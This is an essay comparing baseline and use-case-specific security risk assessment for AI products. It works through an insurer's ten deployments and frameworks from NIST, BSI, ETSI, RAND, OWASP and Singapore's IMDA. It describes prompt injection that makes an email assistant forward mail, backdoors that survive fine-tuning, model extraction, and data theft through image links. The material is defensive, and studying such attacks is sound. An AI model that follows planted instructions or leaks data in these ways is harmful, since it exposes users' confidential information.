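# Baseline versus use-case-specific risk assessment for AI systems

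## What is being assessed: threats, vulnerabilities and risk

Security risk assessment means working out how attackers could harm a system, how likely they are to succeed and how bad the result would be, in order to decide which protections are worth their cost. People who assess AI systems disagree about where to start. Some start with a list of threats they believe every AI system faces, while others start with what a particular system is for.

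The disagreement has practical consequences as soon as an organisation reuses a model. Suppose an insurer licenses one large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to read and write language, and builds it into ten products. One answers questions on the public website, another summarises policy documents for staff, and a third reads and sorts incoming email. The insurer has to decide whether to assess the security risk once or ten times.

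The ten products share a model but differ in their data, users, connections and permissions. A deployment is a model in use with a particular set of these. Each deployment serves a use case, which consists of a task, the people who use the deployment, and whatever its outputs affect. Whether one assessment can cover all ten products depends on which components of risk stay the same wherever the model is used and which are specific to the deployment, so each component needs its own name.

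A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, such as a model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document, or an unpatched server. A threat is an event that could cause harm through a vulnerability, in security usually an attacker's action. Exposure is the extent to which attackers can reach the vulnerability. Impact is the harm that follows if they succeed. Security practitioners divide it into loss of confidentiality (the wrong person sees the information), integrity (someone corrupts it) and availability (the people who need it cannot get it).

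Risk puts these together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the security standards that American federal agencies follow, and NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines risk as typically a function of the adverse impact of an event and the likelihood that it occurs. The usual shorthand is a multiplication:

risk = likelihood × impact

Two of the insurer's products share a vulnerability: the model sometimes follows instructions that a stranger has planted in the text it reads. The policy summariser reads only documents that the insurer's staff wrote, while the email assistant reads whatever anyone sends and can search and forward messages. The figures below are invented and assume at most one attempt a year.

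| | Policy summariser | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt in a year | 5% | 90% |
| Chance that an attempt works | 20% | 20% |
| Likelihood of a successful attack | 1% | 18% |
| Harm if it succeeds | £10,000 | £500,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | £100 | £90,000 |

The vulnerability, shown in the second row, is the same in both columns. Researchers measure something close to it when they report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Yet the email assistant has 900 times the risk because it has 18 times the exposure and 50 times the impact, a difference that could not have been found by examining the model alone.

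A better model would still help both products. If the supplier halves the success rate to 10%, both expected losses halve too, saving £50 in one case and £45,000 in the other. The benefit also depends on exposure, because the likelihood of at least one successful attempt halves only where attempts are rare. An open mailbox could easily receive ten attempts a year, and if each has an independent 20% chance, the likelihood that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Halving the success rate lowers that only to about 65%, a reduction of little more than a quarter.

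The multiplication is a convention, and NIST also allows assessors to rate likelihood and impact in words instead of numbers. The guide provides for assessments at three levels (the whole organisation, a business process, a single information system) and for assessing risks common to shared infrastructure or services, but it doesn't settle the insurer's question. An insurer could treat the model as a shared service, assess it once, and then assess each product for the remaining risks. The amount left to assess for each product depends on the threats.

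### Two groups of threats

The standard reference on attacks against AI is the NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). They classify only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, but point out that many AI systems are also open to attacks more like traditional hacking.

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave or reveal information through its inputs, training data or outputs. In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly alters an input such as an image or a file, often imperceptibly, so that the model misclassifies it. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs, and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into opposing lanes.

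Poisoning attacks happen earlier, during training. Developers of large models collect training data from across the web, and some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its content. Attackers can also offer a model they have tampered with. Either method may create a backdoor, a word or phrase that makes an otherwise normal model do what the attacker wants. Researchers have built backdoors that persist after a customer fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular job). If the insurer used such a model in ten places, the same backdoor could be present in all of them.

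Extraction attacks use a model's answers to learn something secret without changing its behaviour. The secret may be the model itself or something in its training data, since language models memorise some of that data, including email addresses and phone numbers. Attackers cannot recover an exact copy of a model by asking it questions, but they can sometimes build a substitute that performs about as well, and researchers have recovered parts of the internal structure of commercial language models this way. An attacker can use a substitute to avoid licence fees and to practise attacks before trying them on the original.

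Prompt injection is the attack on generative models (those that produce text or images) that comes up most in arguments about deployment. The attacker uses text to make a language model follow their instructions, either by typing it in as the user (direct injection) or through material the model reads, such as a web page or an email (indirect injection). Vassilev and colleagues attribute the problem to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. As a result, a sentence in a customer's letter can work as a command, much as text typed into a web form could once work as a database command. A model inside an email program could receive a message telling it to forward certain mail to the attacker, or to send the same message to everyone in the user's contact list.

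The taxonomy also lists what an attacker needs to control for each attack, and the insurer's products differ in who has that control. Direct prompt injection and model extraction need query access, the ability to send the model questions. Indirect injection needs control over something the model will read. Poisoning needs control over training data or the model's parameters. The website chatbot gives query access to the public, and the policy summariser gives it to employees. An outsider has no obvious way of planting text in the summariser's documents, though a disgruntled employee does.

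All software faces ordinary security threats such as stolen credentials, unpatched components, misconfigured access and compromised suppliers. An AI product also has servers, user accounts and third-party code, all of which can fail without anyone tampering with the model.

In practice, the groups affect each other. Someone who steals a model's files from a badly protected server has committed an ordinary theft, but can then study the model's internals and prepare stronger adversarial attacks on every product that uses it. Routine access management also limits what a novel attack can achieve, because an injected instruction to forward mail can do damage only within the assistant's permissions.

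Vassilev and colleagues attribute threats to both the model and the product. A widely used model's vulnerabilities can affect many downstream applications, and each application can add new routes for attack and new assets to protect, above all its own data. They do not advise on how much risk is acceptable, calling that question "highly contextual and specific to applications and use cases".

### Where baselines come from

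Governments had to choose between common and individual risk assessment for ordinary computer systems long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary in today's debate comes from that earlier work.

A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that lowers the likelihood or impact of a threat, such as encryption or a rule that two people must approve a payment. A control baseline is a fixed minimum set of controls for every system in a class. The American method starts by determining the system's class. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), an agency separately rates the potential impact of a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low (a limited adverse effect), moderate (a serious one) or high (a severe or catastrophic one).

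The system as a whole then takes the highest of its three ratings, because a compromise of one kind usually leads to the others. The policy summariser might rate low for confidentiality and availability but moderate for integrity, since a wrong summary could lead staff to misadvise customers. That would make it a moderate-impact system. If the mailbox holds medical claims, the email assistant might be a high-impact system on confidentiality alone.

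NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) provides a security baseline for each of the three levels and a single privacy baseline for all of them. Federal agencies must implement a minimum set of controls, and anyone else may use the baselines.

After choosing a baseline, the organisation tailors it to the particular system. It may adjust a control, drop one that has nothing to apply to, replace one with another that protects about as well, or add controls against a threat that the baseline leaves out. It must account for every control in the baseline, and a responsible official approves the plan that records the changes and the reasons for them. Tailoring can also mark some controls as common, so that one team implements them and many systems inherit them. NIST expects this to save money by spreading the cost over many systems, and to give more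 consistent protection than separate teams would.

When many systems need the same adjustments, a community can publish them once as an overlay, a set of controls already tailored to one type of system or use. Industrial control systems have one, and NIST (2026) is drafting overlays for AI. The US Department of Defense (2025) has published a guide to tailoring its cybersecurity risk management to AI systems.

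The baselines support the idea of a common minimum, but the process as a whole does not treat all systems alike. The impact rating and the tailoring both depend on the facts of a system, so the insurer's ten products could end up with three different baselines although they share a model. The rating is based only on the worst harm that could follow, not on how likely it is. NIST accounted for likelihood through assumptions about typical use that it built into the baselines, for instance that systems are networked, serve many users and hold information for days or weeks. The baselines do not address insiders or persistent, well-resourced attackers, and an organisation that faces either will probably need more controls.

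Germany's IT-Grundschutz, roughly "basic IT protection", is an older scheme that relies more on standard protection. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) introduced it in 1994. According to BSI's *IT-Grundschutz Methodology* (2008), one of its main aims was to make security cheaper by offering reusable bundles of familiar safeguards, called modules. These cover things that most organisations have, from server rooms and laptops to email and databases. *IT-Grundschutz*, a description by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, notes that each module comes with a list of typical threats. BSI had, in effect, done the threat analysis in advance. The organisation describes its systems in terms of the modules, compares the recommended safeguards with those it already has, and closes the gaps. By 2008 the catalogues ran to more than 4,000 pages.

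For information with normal protection requirements, BSI considers that enough, and the organisation need not carry out a full risk analysis of its own. BSI's *Glossary and definition of terms* requires an additional analysis where a system has increased protection requirements, where the modules cannot describe it adequately, or where the organisation operates it in an atypical way. An AI email assistant that acts on its own reading of a stranger's message could plausibly have met all three conditions when such products were new. In the current standard, 200-2, BSI has added basic and core protection alongside the standard approach.

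### Present everywhere and treated alike everywhere

Neither scheme required anyone to show that all systems face the same risk. People arguing about AI security often conflate the claim that a threat is present in every deployment with the claim that it should be treated the same way in every deployment.

An assessor can accept that a threat is present in every system without accepting that every system needs the same treatment. Password theft threatens every system with a login, but the American method still puts more controls on a high-impact system than on a low-impact one. An assessor can also favour equal treatment without believing that the threat is equally present everywhere. If a control is cheap and working out which products need it is expensive, the insurer may sensibly apply it to all ten, including some where the threat barely arises. BSI makes this kind of argument from expense,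 and evidence that a particular product is safe from the threat does not refute it.

The claim that "every deployment has a prompt injection risk" has three possible meanings. It may mean that every language model has the vulnerability, which can be checked by testing models. It may mean that some attacker can reach the vulnerability in every deployment, which depends on who supplies the text. Or it may mean that the expected harm is always large enough to act on, which is doubtful for the product with £100 a year at stake in the invented figures above. A baseline risk is one that assessors assume in every deployment before they know anything about its use. Assessors who use the term should say which of these three meanings they intend.

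The insurer could approach its ten products in three ways. On the baseline view, adversarial attacks and ordinary security threats are present in every deployment, so the insurer should give all ten products the same minimum protection before considering what each is for. On the use-case-specific view, risk exists only where a particular attacker can do particular harm, so the insurer has to assess each product separately to determine which threats matter. On the layered view, the insurer sets one control baseline for all ten, then adds or adjusts controls for each product according to its use.

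## The case for treating these risks as present in every deployment

Two recent documents give instructions based on the baseline view. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard, EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), written for the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, offers guidance for AI systems of any type.

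Of the five arguments for a common minimum, the two about the model and the software around it are meant to show that the threats are present in every deployment. The other three, about changing uses, cost and poor assessment, are reasons to protect every deployment even if some face little threat.

### Weaknesses that arrive with the model and its software

A company that licenses a model also takes on its weaknesses. RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) sorts attacks into six categories: input manipulation, data poisoning, model tampering, model inversion (inferring sensitive facts about training data from a model's answers), data extraction and model extraction. RAND argues that the same underlying vulnerabilities apply whether a model processes language, images, genomes or sensor readings, though the technique varies. An attacker might write a misleading prompt for a language model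 but corrupt a robot's sensor signals.

In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in each part of a generative AI system, from the training data to the interface. They identified 31 classes of weakness. Most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws and often result from how models learn and what data they learn from, neither of which a customer who rents access to a model can correct.

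This is good evidence that all ten of the insurer's products share some vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show that an attacker can reach them in all ten, or that much harm would follow. RAND scores each category of attack for difficulty and consequence, and its criteria for a high consequence include exposure of sensitive data and loss of operational control. An attack on a policy summariser that holds no sensitive data and cannot act on its own output would be unlikely to meet either criterion, so a score for the category can't hold for every deployment. ETSI's response to shared weaknesses also depends on assessing the individual system. Under provision 5.1.3-2, developers must tell the organisations running a system about any threat the developers cannot resolve, so that those organisations can work out how it affects them.

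The argument that every deployment carries the risks of ordinary software is easier to accept. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) covers weaknesses in an AI system's data, software infrastructure, runtime environment and hardware as well as in the model. *Critical AI Security Guidelines* groups the conventional controls together so that organisations can bring AI systems into their existing security management.

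The risks that AI shares with other software are a reason to extend existing baselines to AI products, and an organisation that follows NIST or BSI already has such a baseline. These shared risks do not justify a special requirement about prompt injection. For that, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) relies on the ways AI differs from other software, such as its exposure to data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. A defender of a full AI baseline needs both arguments, as well as evidence that the common controls prevent harm.

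### Changing uses, cost and poor assessment

Suppose the insurer approves its policy summariser because only staff write the documents it reads. Months later, a team starts giving it letters from claimants. Outsiders can now plant instructions in the text, although nobody has changed the model or revisited the approval. If the insurer reviews each product once a year and such a change is equally likely on any day, the new exposure goes unexamined for six months on average. Minimum controls that apply to every deployment, whatever its stated use, offer some protection in the meantime.

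When ETSI (2026) launched a standard for continuous compliance, it said that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough because AI systems change through updates, retraining and adaptation to new data. But an organisation can also respond to change by reassessing sooner. EN 304 223 requires organisations to address the security risks of any new setting or configuration option, and recommends that developers test a major update as if it were a new model. The baseline has a clearer advantage when nobody notices the change, provided that it contains a control relevant to the new threat; two-step login, for example, would not address a threat posed by a claimant's letter.

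Published baselines go out of date too. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that security measures become obsolete before organisations implement them, because AI capabilities advance faster than institutions do. That is a reason not to rely on either last year's assessment or last year's list of minimum controls.

The argument from cost can be written as a comparison. Let *n* be the number of products, *A* the cost of analysing one of them, *C* the cost of adding a set of controls to one product, and *p* the share of products that need those controls. Let *F* be the one-off cost of designing the common set. Analysing each product and protecting only those that need it costs *n*(*A* + *pC*), while protecting all of them without analysis costs *F* + *nC*. The common approach is cheaper when

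*A* > *F*/*n* + (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose, using invented figures, that three of the ten products need protection, analysis costs £5,000 a product, controls cost £1,000 a product, and the common design costs £20,000. Analysing every product and protecting only those three costs £53,000, while applying the common design to all ten costs £30,000. If the controls cost £8,000 a product, perhaps because someone has to review every output, the totals are £74,000 and £100,000. The common approach therefore saves money when cheap controls are used across many products, but not when the controls are expensive and few products need them.

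ETSI's *A world first* (2026) promises businesses lower compliance costs but gives no figure. The AI Standards Hub expects a common baseline to help organisations write supplier requirements and produce evidence for audits. Reusing an older baseline may save more. SecurityBrief reports that the Center for Internet Security adapted its existing controls to AI instead of introducing a new framework. Overlapping baselines could cancel the benefit. The industry body techUK warned the UK government that, as presented, using its AI code alongside its code for software vendors would take significant effort. The formula also assumes that common controls replace analysis entirely, but EN 304 223 requires some analysis as well.

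The remaining argument is that some organisations cannot assess their systems well. In Cisco's research, only 29% of companies said they were fully equipped against AI threats. This is weak evidence, since Cisco sells security products and the companies were rating their own readiness, not their skill at assessment. But techUK also pointed to a significant shortage of people able to assure the security of AI systems, and the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) describes a recognition that organisations underestimate these risks. An organisation that underestimates a risk will choose too few controls and record in good faith that they are sufficient, and a required minimum set of controls limits the effect of that mistake.

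This is probably the strongest argument, because it holds even if risk varies greatly between uses. It works best for controls that a non-specialist can install and check, such as two-step login. It works less well for a general duty to resist adversarial attacks, because meeting that duty takes the skill that is scarce.

### What the European standard requires

EN 304 223 applies to AI models and systems, including those with deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind generative AI. It covers them whatever their purpose, except that ETSI did not design it for academics who build and test systems only for research.

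The standard has 13 principles, arranged in five phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of AI threats<br>2. Design for security as well as function and performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate |
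| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations<br>12. Monitor behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Each principle contains provisions that use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Most requirements apply to three groups: developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who deploy and maintain it; and data custodians, who control the permissions and integrity of its data. One organisation can belong to several groups. The insurer operates all ten products and holds their data, and it would probably also count as a developer because it builds them around a licensed model.

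Developers must test what they release, record where public training data came from, and publish cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of the components they share so recipients can detect tampering. System operators must test a system before deployment, log what it and its users do, and tell users how it will use their data. Data custodians must ensure the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data.

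ETSI's Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and system operators to design and implement AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. It makes no exception for low-risk uses, so ETSI assumes that every system needs some resistance to attack, which is the central claim of the baseline view.

The provision does not specify how much resistance to adversarial attacks a system needs. It names no attacks and sets no acceptable attack success rate. It can hardly require immunity, because ETSI also warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after organisations apply controls. The scope of the duty is also unclear. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to cause errors or unintended outcomes through specially crafted inputs, which excludes copying a model by asking it ordinary questions. A separate provision covers such copying by requiring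 developers who offer outside access to a model to control attacks made through that access, for example by limiting the rate of queries.

### From the British code to four kinds of system

The text began in Britain, where the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidelines for secure AI development in 2023. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* proposed building on them with a voluntary code of baseline requirements "for all AI technologies". The government published the final Code on 31 January 2025 and took it to ETSI, which issued a technical specification based on it that April and the full European standard in December. The ministry responsible, DSIT (2025), promised to update the Code to match ETSI's text.

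DSIT also commissioned the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at Kainos. The guide shows how different organisations could meet each provision. The Code's provision 2.2 has the same wording as ETSI's 5.1.2-2, and the guide's general advice is to model the threats, include standardised controls in the design, document them and write tests to verify that each one works.

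The details then depend on the system:

- For a chatbot built on another company's language model, the developer should combine general application security with checks on inputs to prevent prompt injection, and should prevent the exposure of sensitive data.
- For a system that detects fraudulent transactions, the concerns are poisoning, evasion and model extraction. Prompt injection does not appear.
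- A company that builds and sells access to a large language model should model threats to both its development and its operation, including attempts to extract data or bypass safety measures, and should examine the interfaces that customers use.
- A small organisation developing an open-access language model can use a lighter form of threat modelling, but should consider how other people might use the model and what safeguards would protect them.

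The guidance under this provision varies more with the kind of model and the organisation's role in supplying it than with the consequences of failure. In the chatbot example, the same guidance applies to a shop that recommends products, a hospital that gives general health advice and a council that handles planning applications. A supporter of the baseline view could reasonably cite this as evidence that common guidance can be very useful without detailed facts about use. But the guidance for the chatbot's developer starts with identifying the risks specific to that application, and a hospital that does this properly should get a different answer from a shop.

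### RAND's minimum controls

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* describes baseline controls as "what every system must have". Further controls for each phase describe how to implement, expand or adapt this minimum as a system develops. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), by contrast, denies that there is a universal baseline.

For the design phase, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes multifactor authentication for all access to cloud data, encryption of stored data, role-based permissions, and rigorous vetting of data suppliers. It also says employees should learn to recognise attempts to manipulate them. RAND says the list is this broad because systems for images, audio, prediction and text face security risks with a similar lifecycle and benefit from the same foundational controls.

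Most of these measures would suit the insurer whatever its products did, but some depend on particular facilities. RAND lists guards, biometric entry systems and 90 days of access records for computing equipment on an organisation's own premises, and an insurer that rents a model over the internet may have no such equipment. The baseline also includes restricting sensitive data by security clearance level, and the insurer probably has no such levels. "Every system" therefore has to mean every system to which the control can apply.

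The baseline also varies by use once a system is in operation. For this phase, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists detailed controls separately for products that outsiders use and for internal operations. Both lists call for protected credentials and monitoring for misuse. Only the external list includes strict input checking, though RAND's overview of the phase recommends input checking generally. Restricting a language model's access to internal services and network resources appears only in the internal list.

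The insurer's email assistant is used by employees, which suggests the internal list, but strangers write much of what it reads, so input checking is also important. The insurer would be wise to apply both lists, and it would discover this only by examining where the assistant's input comes from.

### Where both documents leave room for judgement

Provision 5.1.3-1 of the European standard requires developers and system operators to analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems. ETSI recommends regular threat modelling that includes attacks specific to AI. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires operators to choose controls based on several considerations, including implementation cost and their own risk tolerance, a choice that a pure baseline would not give them.

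In the earlier example, halving the attack success rate was worth £50 a year for the policy summariser and £45,000 for the email assistant. If a filter that does this costs £5,000 a year for each product, the insurer has an obvious reason to buy it for the assistant but little reason to for the summariser. Under 5.1.2-2, the insurer must still design the summariser to withstand attack, but it could do so cheaply, for example by giving the model no way to send anything.

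ETSI thus treats the vulnerability as common to all AI systems, but leaves each organisation to determine whether an attacker can reach it in a given deployment and whether the likely harm justifies more spending. ETSI also limits every AI system's access to other systems to what its function requires, and the organisation must assess the risk of that access. To apply this rule to the email assistant, the organisation must decide whether the assistant needs to forward mail.

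RAND's method, which Hodgson and colleagues call risk-based, departs from a pure baseline. To rank the controls for each phase, the researchers used lists of threats from the software security community OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. They assigned each threat a weight and added up the weights to estimate which controls could reduce risk most. In the simplest version of such a calculation, a control that mitigates threats with weights of 3, 2 and 1 scores 6.

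Such a sum favours controls that act on many threats at once. RAND links restricting a model's interface to authorised users with five threats, including model theft and broken authentication. But an organisation that rents its model has less to fear from theft than the model's developer does, and weighting the threats differently could change the ranking of controls. RAND acknowledges that an organisation's risk profile may differ and offers the ranking as a starting point. RAND's *Risk Assessment and Security Control Prioritization Tool* goes further towards individual assessment by tailoring its advice on controls to the user's answers.

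### The checklist objection

A fixed list of requirements can lead people to satisfy the list and stop thinking about attackers. The insurer might give its email assistant multifactor login, encrypted storage and an incident plan, pass an audit, and still have a product that forwards confidential mail when a stranger emails it instructions to do so.

Defenders of the Code and the standard can reply that these set out what an organisation must achieve and let it choose how. Sotiropoulos states that organisations can meet the provisions with solutions other than those in the guide, and that a provision may not apply because of the type of model they use. Threat analysis is also a requirement, so an insurer that had never considered hostile email would not comply, however many other entries it had completed.

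This reply answers the objection to the text of the standard, but it is less convincing about how organisations will behave, because an auditor can check that a threat analysis exists much more easily than whether it is any good. The reply also partly departs from the pure baseline view, since the minimum now includes an assessment of the particular system.

ETSI took a similar approach in its earlier security baseline for internet-connected consumer devices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, that standard also focuses on outcomes and lets manufacturers choose suitable solutions, while a companion specification provides a method for testing products against it. The standard targets elementary attacks, such as guessing an obvious password, which testers can check for in much the same way on every device.

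TS 104 216, the companion document for AI, covers how to evaluate systems against EN 304 223. It was still in development when Wired-Gov published the announcement of the new standard. ETSI has also planned a report that applies the principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. These would make results easier to compare but bring the standard closer to a checklist. Testing whether an email assistant can withstand adversarial attacks requires deciding which attacks to try, how many times to try them and what success rate to accept. EN 304 223 doesn't specify these, so assessors will have to decide them from the facts of the deployment unless a companion document sets them for everyone.

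## The case for assessing each use case separately

Supporters of use-case-specific assessment would start with the facts of each deployment. In their view, an insurer learns very little from knowing that ten products share a vulnerability until someone works out, for each product, who could exploit it, why they would and what would happen if they did.

### What turns a vulnerability into a risk

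A vulnerability harms nobody unless an attacker can exploit it and has a reason to. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* illustrates this with a model that diagnoses skin disease from photographs. A misleading picture could fool the model, but a patient gains nothing from a wrong diagnosis and has little control over the picture, other than by painting their skin. In OWASP's second scenario, the patient wants compensation from a restaurant whose food supposedly caused the disease, and so has a motive to fake the symptoms, although the model is no weaker than before. A spam filter faces this threat constantly, because any spammer profits from getting past it and can try by adding a few words to an email.

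The impact of an attack varies at least as much between use cases. If someone persuades a chatbot to insult them, the insult offends only the person who requested it, and OWASP leaves each organisation to decide whether that matters. The same technique could be far more serious on a ship where a model can close watertight doors. What a model can read, what it has permission to do and whom its outputs affect all depend on the deployment.

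If risk varies this much, uniform controls will waste money on some products and leave others with too little protection. An organisation has no reason to defend training data against model inversion if the data contains nothing sensitive. Yet one OWASP contributor reports seeing many protections against threats that don't matter, though this evidence is anecdotal. OWASP also warns that many controls are expensive and that those that change how a model learns can have unintended side effects, so an unnecessary control may make a product worse as well as more expensive.

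In the earlier invented figures, a £5,000 filter saved £45,000 a year on the email assistant but only £50 on the policy summariser. If the other eight products resemble the summariser, fitting the filter to all ten would cost £50,000 and save only £45,450 a year.

The insurer could instead spend £50,000 analysing the ten products and £20,000 to have staff approve every message before the assistant forwards it. If approval cuts the success rate from 20% to 2%, the assistant's expected loss falls from £90,000 to £9,000, so the insurer spends £70,000 to save £81,000. Much of the analysis will still be useful the following year. But if the assessors overlook the email assistant, the insurer spends £50,000 on analysis without reducing its expected loss.

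### OWASP's decision tree

The AI Exchange has more than 170 authors, and the group has also contributed text to European and international standards. Its method starts with a catalogue of threats to the assets that AI adds to a system, such as models, training data and prompts. The assessor then answers questions about the system, and each answer determines whether a threat stays on the list.

The table applies the questions to the insurer's website chatbot. In this example, a supplier trained the model and runs it, the chatbot answers from published policy documents, its standing instructions contain no secrets, and it cannot take any action.

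| Question | Threats that depend on the answer | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative? | Direct and indirect prompt injection | Yes. Direct injection stays, because anyone can type a question. Indirect injection goes, because outsiders do not write the documents. |
| Who trains or fine-tunes the model? | Supplier: a model that arrives already poisoned. Own organisation: poisoned training data, or tampering during development. | The supplier. Only the first threat stays. |
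| Does the system add text to the model's input? | Manipulation of that text, or theft of it from storage | Yes. Manipulation stays. Theft goes, because the text is not sensitive. |
| Who runs the model? | Tampering with the model while it is in use | The supplier, which has to prevent it. |
| Does the model classify things, as in spam or fraud detection? | Evasion | No. The threat goes. |
| Does the organisation train the model on sensitive data? | Disclosure in answers, model inversion, membership inference, theft of the data | No. All four go. |
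| Does the organisation train the model, and is it either valuable property or open to evasion? | Model theft | No. The threat goes. |
| Is the input sensitive? | Leaks of what users type | Yes, since customers may describe illnesses. The threat stays. |
| Does the model produce text? | Output that carries a conventional attack, such as malicious code on a web page | Yes. The threat stays. |

Direct prompt injection needs assessing only if an attacker can supply input and the output could do harm. If so, OWASP advises checking whether the model's supplier has already done enough to prevent it, using published tests or new ones built around the harm that matters in this use. The risk of a model providing a poison recipe might be acceptable if many other models would provide the same one. Membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training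 data, matters only when being in that data reveals something about the person. OWASP's example is a model trained on criminals' histories, where membership identifies someone as a convicted or alleged criminal.

The questions about training data also apply to text the system adds to a prompt, since the model can repeat that text in its answers. If the insurer gave the chatbot access to customers' files, disclosure would again be a risk to assess, even though the insurer had not trained a model.

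To judge impact, the assessor also asks whether the model can trigger actions, which usually makes every kind of manipulation more serious. The assessor then checks for the "lethal trifecta": an attacker can influence what the model reads, the model can access sensitive data, and it can send data where the attacker will see it. The insurer's email assistant meets all three conditions. Removing any one of them would prevent an attacker from stealing data this way.

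Some agents, systems whose model chooses and carries out actions, read untrusted text but have no means of sending anything out. If the organisation using such an agent is worried only about leaked data, OWASP regards indirect prompt injection as theoretical and sees no need to treat it. A strict supporter of baselines would reject that conclusion, and ETSI's requirement to withstand adversarial attacks makes no such exception.

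The conclusion depends on two assumptions that an assessor could get wrong. The first is that leaked data is the only risk, which would not be true of a policy summariser if a planted sentence could make it misstate a customer's cover. The second is that the system has no way to send data. OWASP points out that an attacker can make a model include a link to an image on the attacker's server, with the stolen data written into the web address. If the image loads automatically on the user's screen, the data reaches that server, even though nobody gave the model permission to send a message.

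Some threats remain relevant however an organisation answers OWASP's questions. OWASP says every organisation should protect its AI from overuse that makes it unavailable or runs up costs, and every AI system needs conventional application and operational security. OWASP therefore supports use-case-specific assessment for most adversarial attacks, but something close to the baseline view for ordinary threats.

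### From possible threats to chosen controls

The remaining threats are only possibilities, and the assessor next estimates the likelihood of each. OWASP collects factors from several established methods:

- how much access attackers have, and how many potential attackers there are
- what they could gain, and their chance of getting caught
- their skills, tools and budget
- how susceptible the system is
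- what past incidents and attempts show.

Of the risk factors, only susceptibility is mainly a property of the model, while the others change with the deployment. Relying on public data can also make an attack more likely. OWASP gives the example of a lender whose model relies on public credit scores, which leaves the model open to poisoning that could distort loan decisions.

The assessor considers direct impacts, such as corrupted data or an outage, and indirect ones, such as fines and lost reputation. Many organisations then place each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact and deal first with those that are high on both. They can reduce a risk with controls, transfer it (for example through insurance), avoid it by not using AI for the task, or accept it.

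Someone must also take responsibility for each threat. By default that is the organisation that builds and deploys the system, but if a supplier hosts the model, the two share the responsibility. The chatbot's supplier must stop anyone tampering with the running model, while the insurer must protect the policy documents. OWASP advises the insurer to get assurance, for instance through audits, that the supplier does its part. Suppliers are often not very open about their security measures. If the insurer can't find out enough, it has to accept the risk, add its own protection or choose another supplier.

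Assessing each use case answers part of the baseline view's argument about weaknesses already present in a model. A customer usually cannot retrain a supplier's model, but it can decide what the model can access. OWASP advises assuming that prompt injection can still happen despite the supplier's training and added filters, and restricting the model's permissions to limit the damage. Choosing those permissions requires knowing what the product is for.

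Finally, the organisation selects controls by weighing their cost against the risk and their effectiveness, starting with the highest risks and the cheapest measures. It adjusts settings such as the threshold at which a filter blocks an input, tests the result, and decides whether it can accept the residual risk. It repeats the process regularly and whenever a change warrants it. The case for separate assessment depends on this repetition because use cases change. If the insurer starts giving claimants' letters to its policy summariser, an assessment that ruled out indirect injection last year is no longer valid.

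### Singapore's pass marks

IMDA, a government body, applied similar reasoning to testing in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). These voluntary guidelines are for checking products built on large language models before release. IMDA drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real products, and on a consultation with more than 60.

The kit covers the five risks that IMDA considers most common for businesses:

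- hallucination and inaccuracy
- bias in decision making
- undesirable content, such as hateful or illegal material
- data leakage
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which includes direct and indirect prompt injection.

Although the kit uses a common list, IMDA says "the simple answer is no" when it asks whether one baseline can apply to all applications, because a medical diagnosis tool needs greater accuracy than a general enquiry service. IMDA uses "baseline safety and reliability" to mean that a product has reached a pass mark set by the organisation responsible for it, which is different from a control baseline. A reader who saw only the word "baseline" could easily think the kit sets one standard for every application.

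IMDA illustrates how to choose risks with a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on triage (how urgently someone needs care). The assessor lists these uses, checks which of the five risks apply to each, and decides which are material, generally because a bad output could have legal or reputational consequences. Inaccuracy matters for both uses, since the chatbot might omit a condition from a history or recommend the wrong treatment. Bias matters for triage because the chatbot might systematically recommend less care for some groups. IMDA ranks data leakage and adversarial prompts lower because the chatbot is internal, though whether that justifies the lower ranking is disputable.

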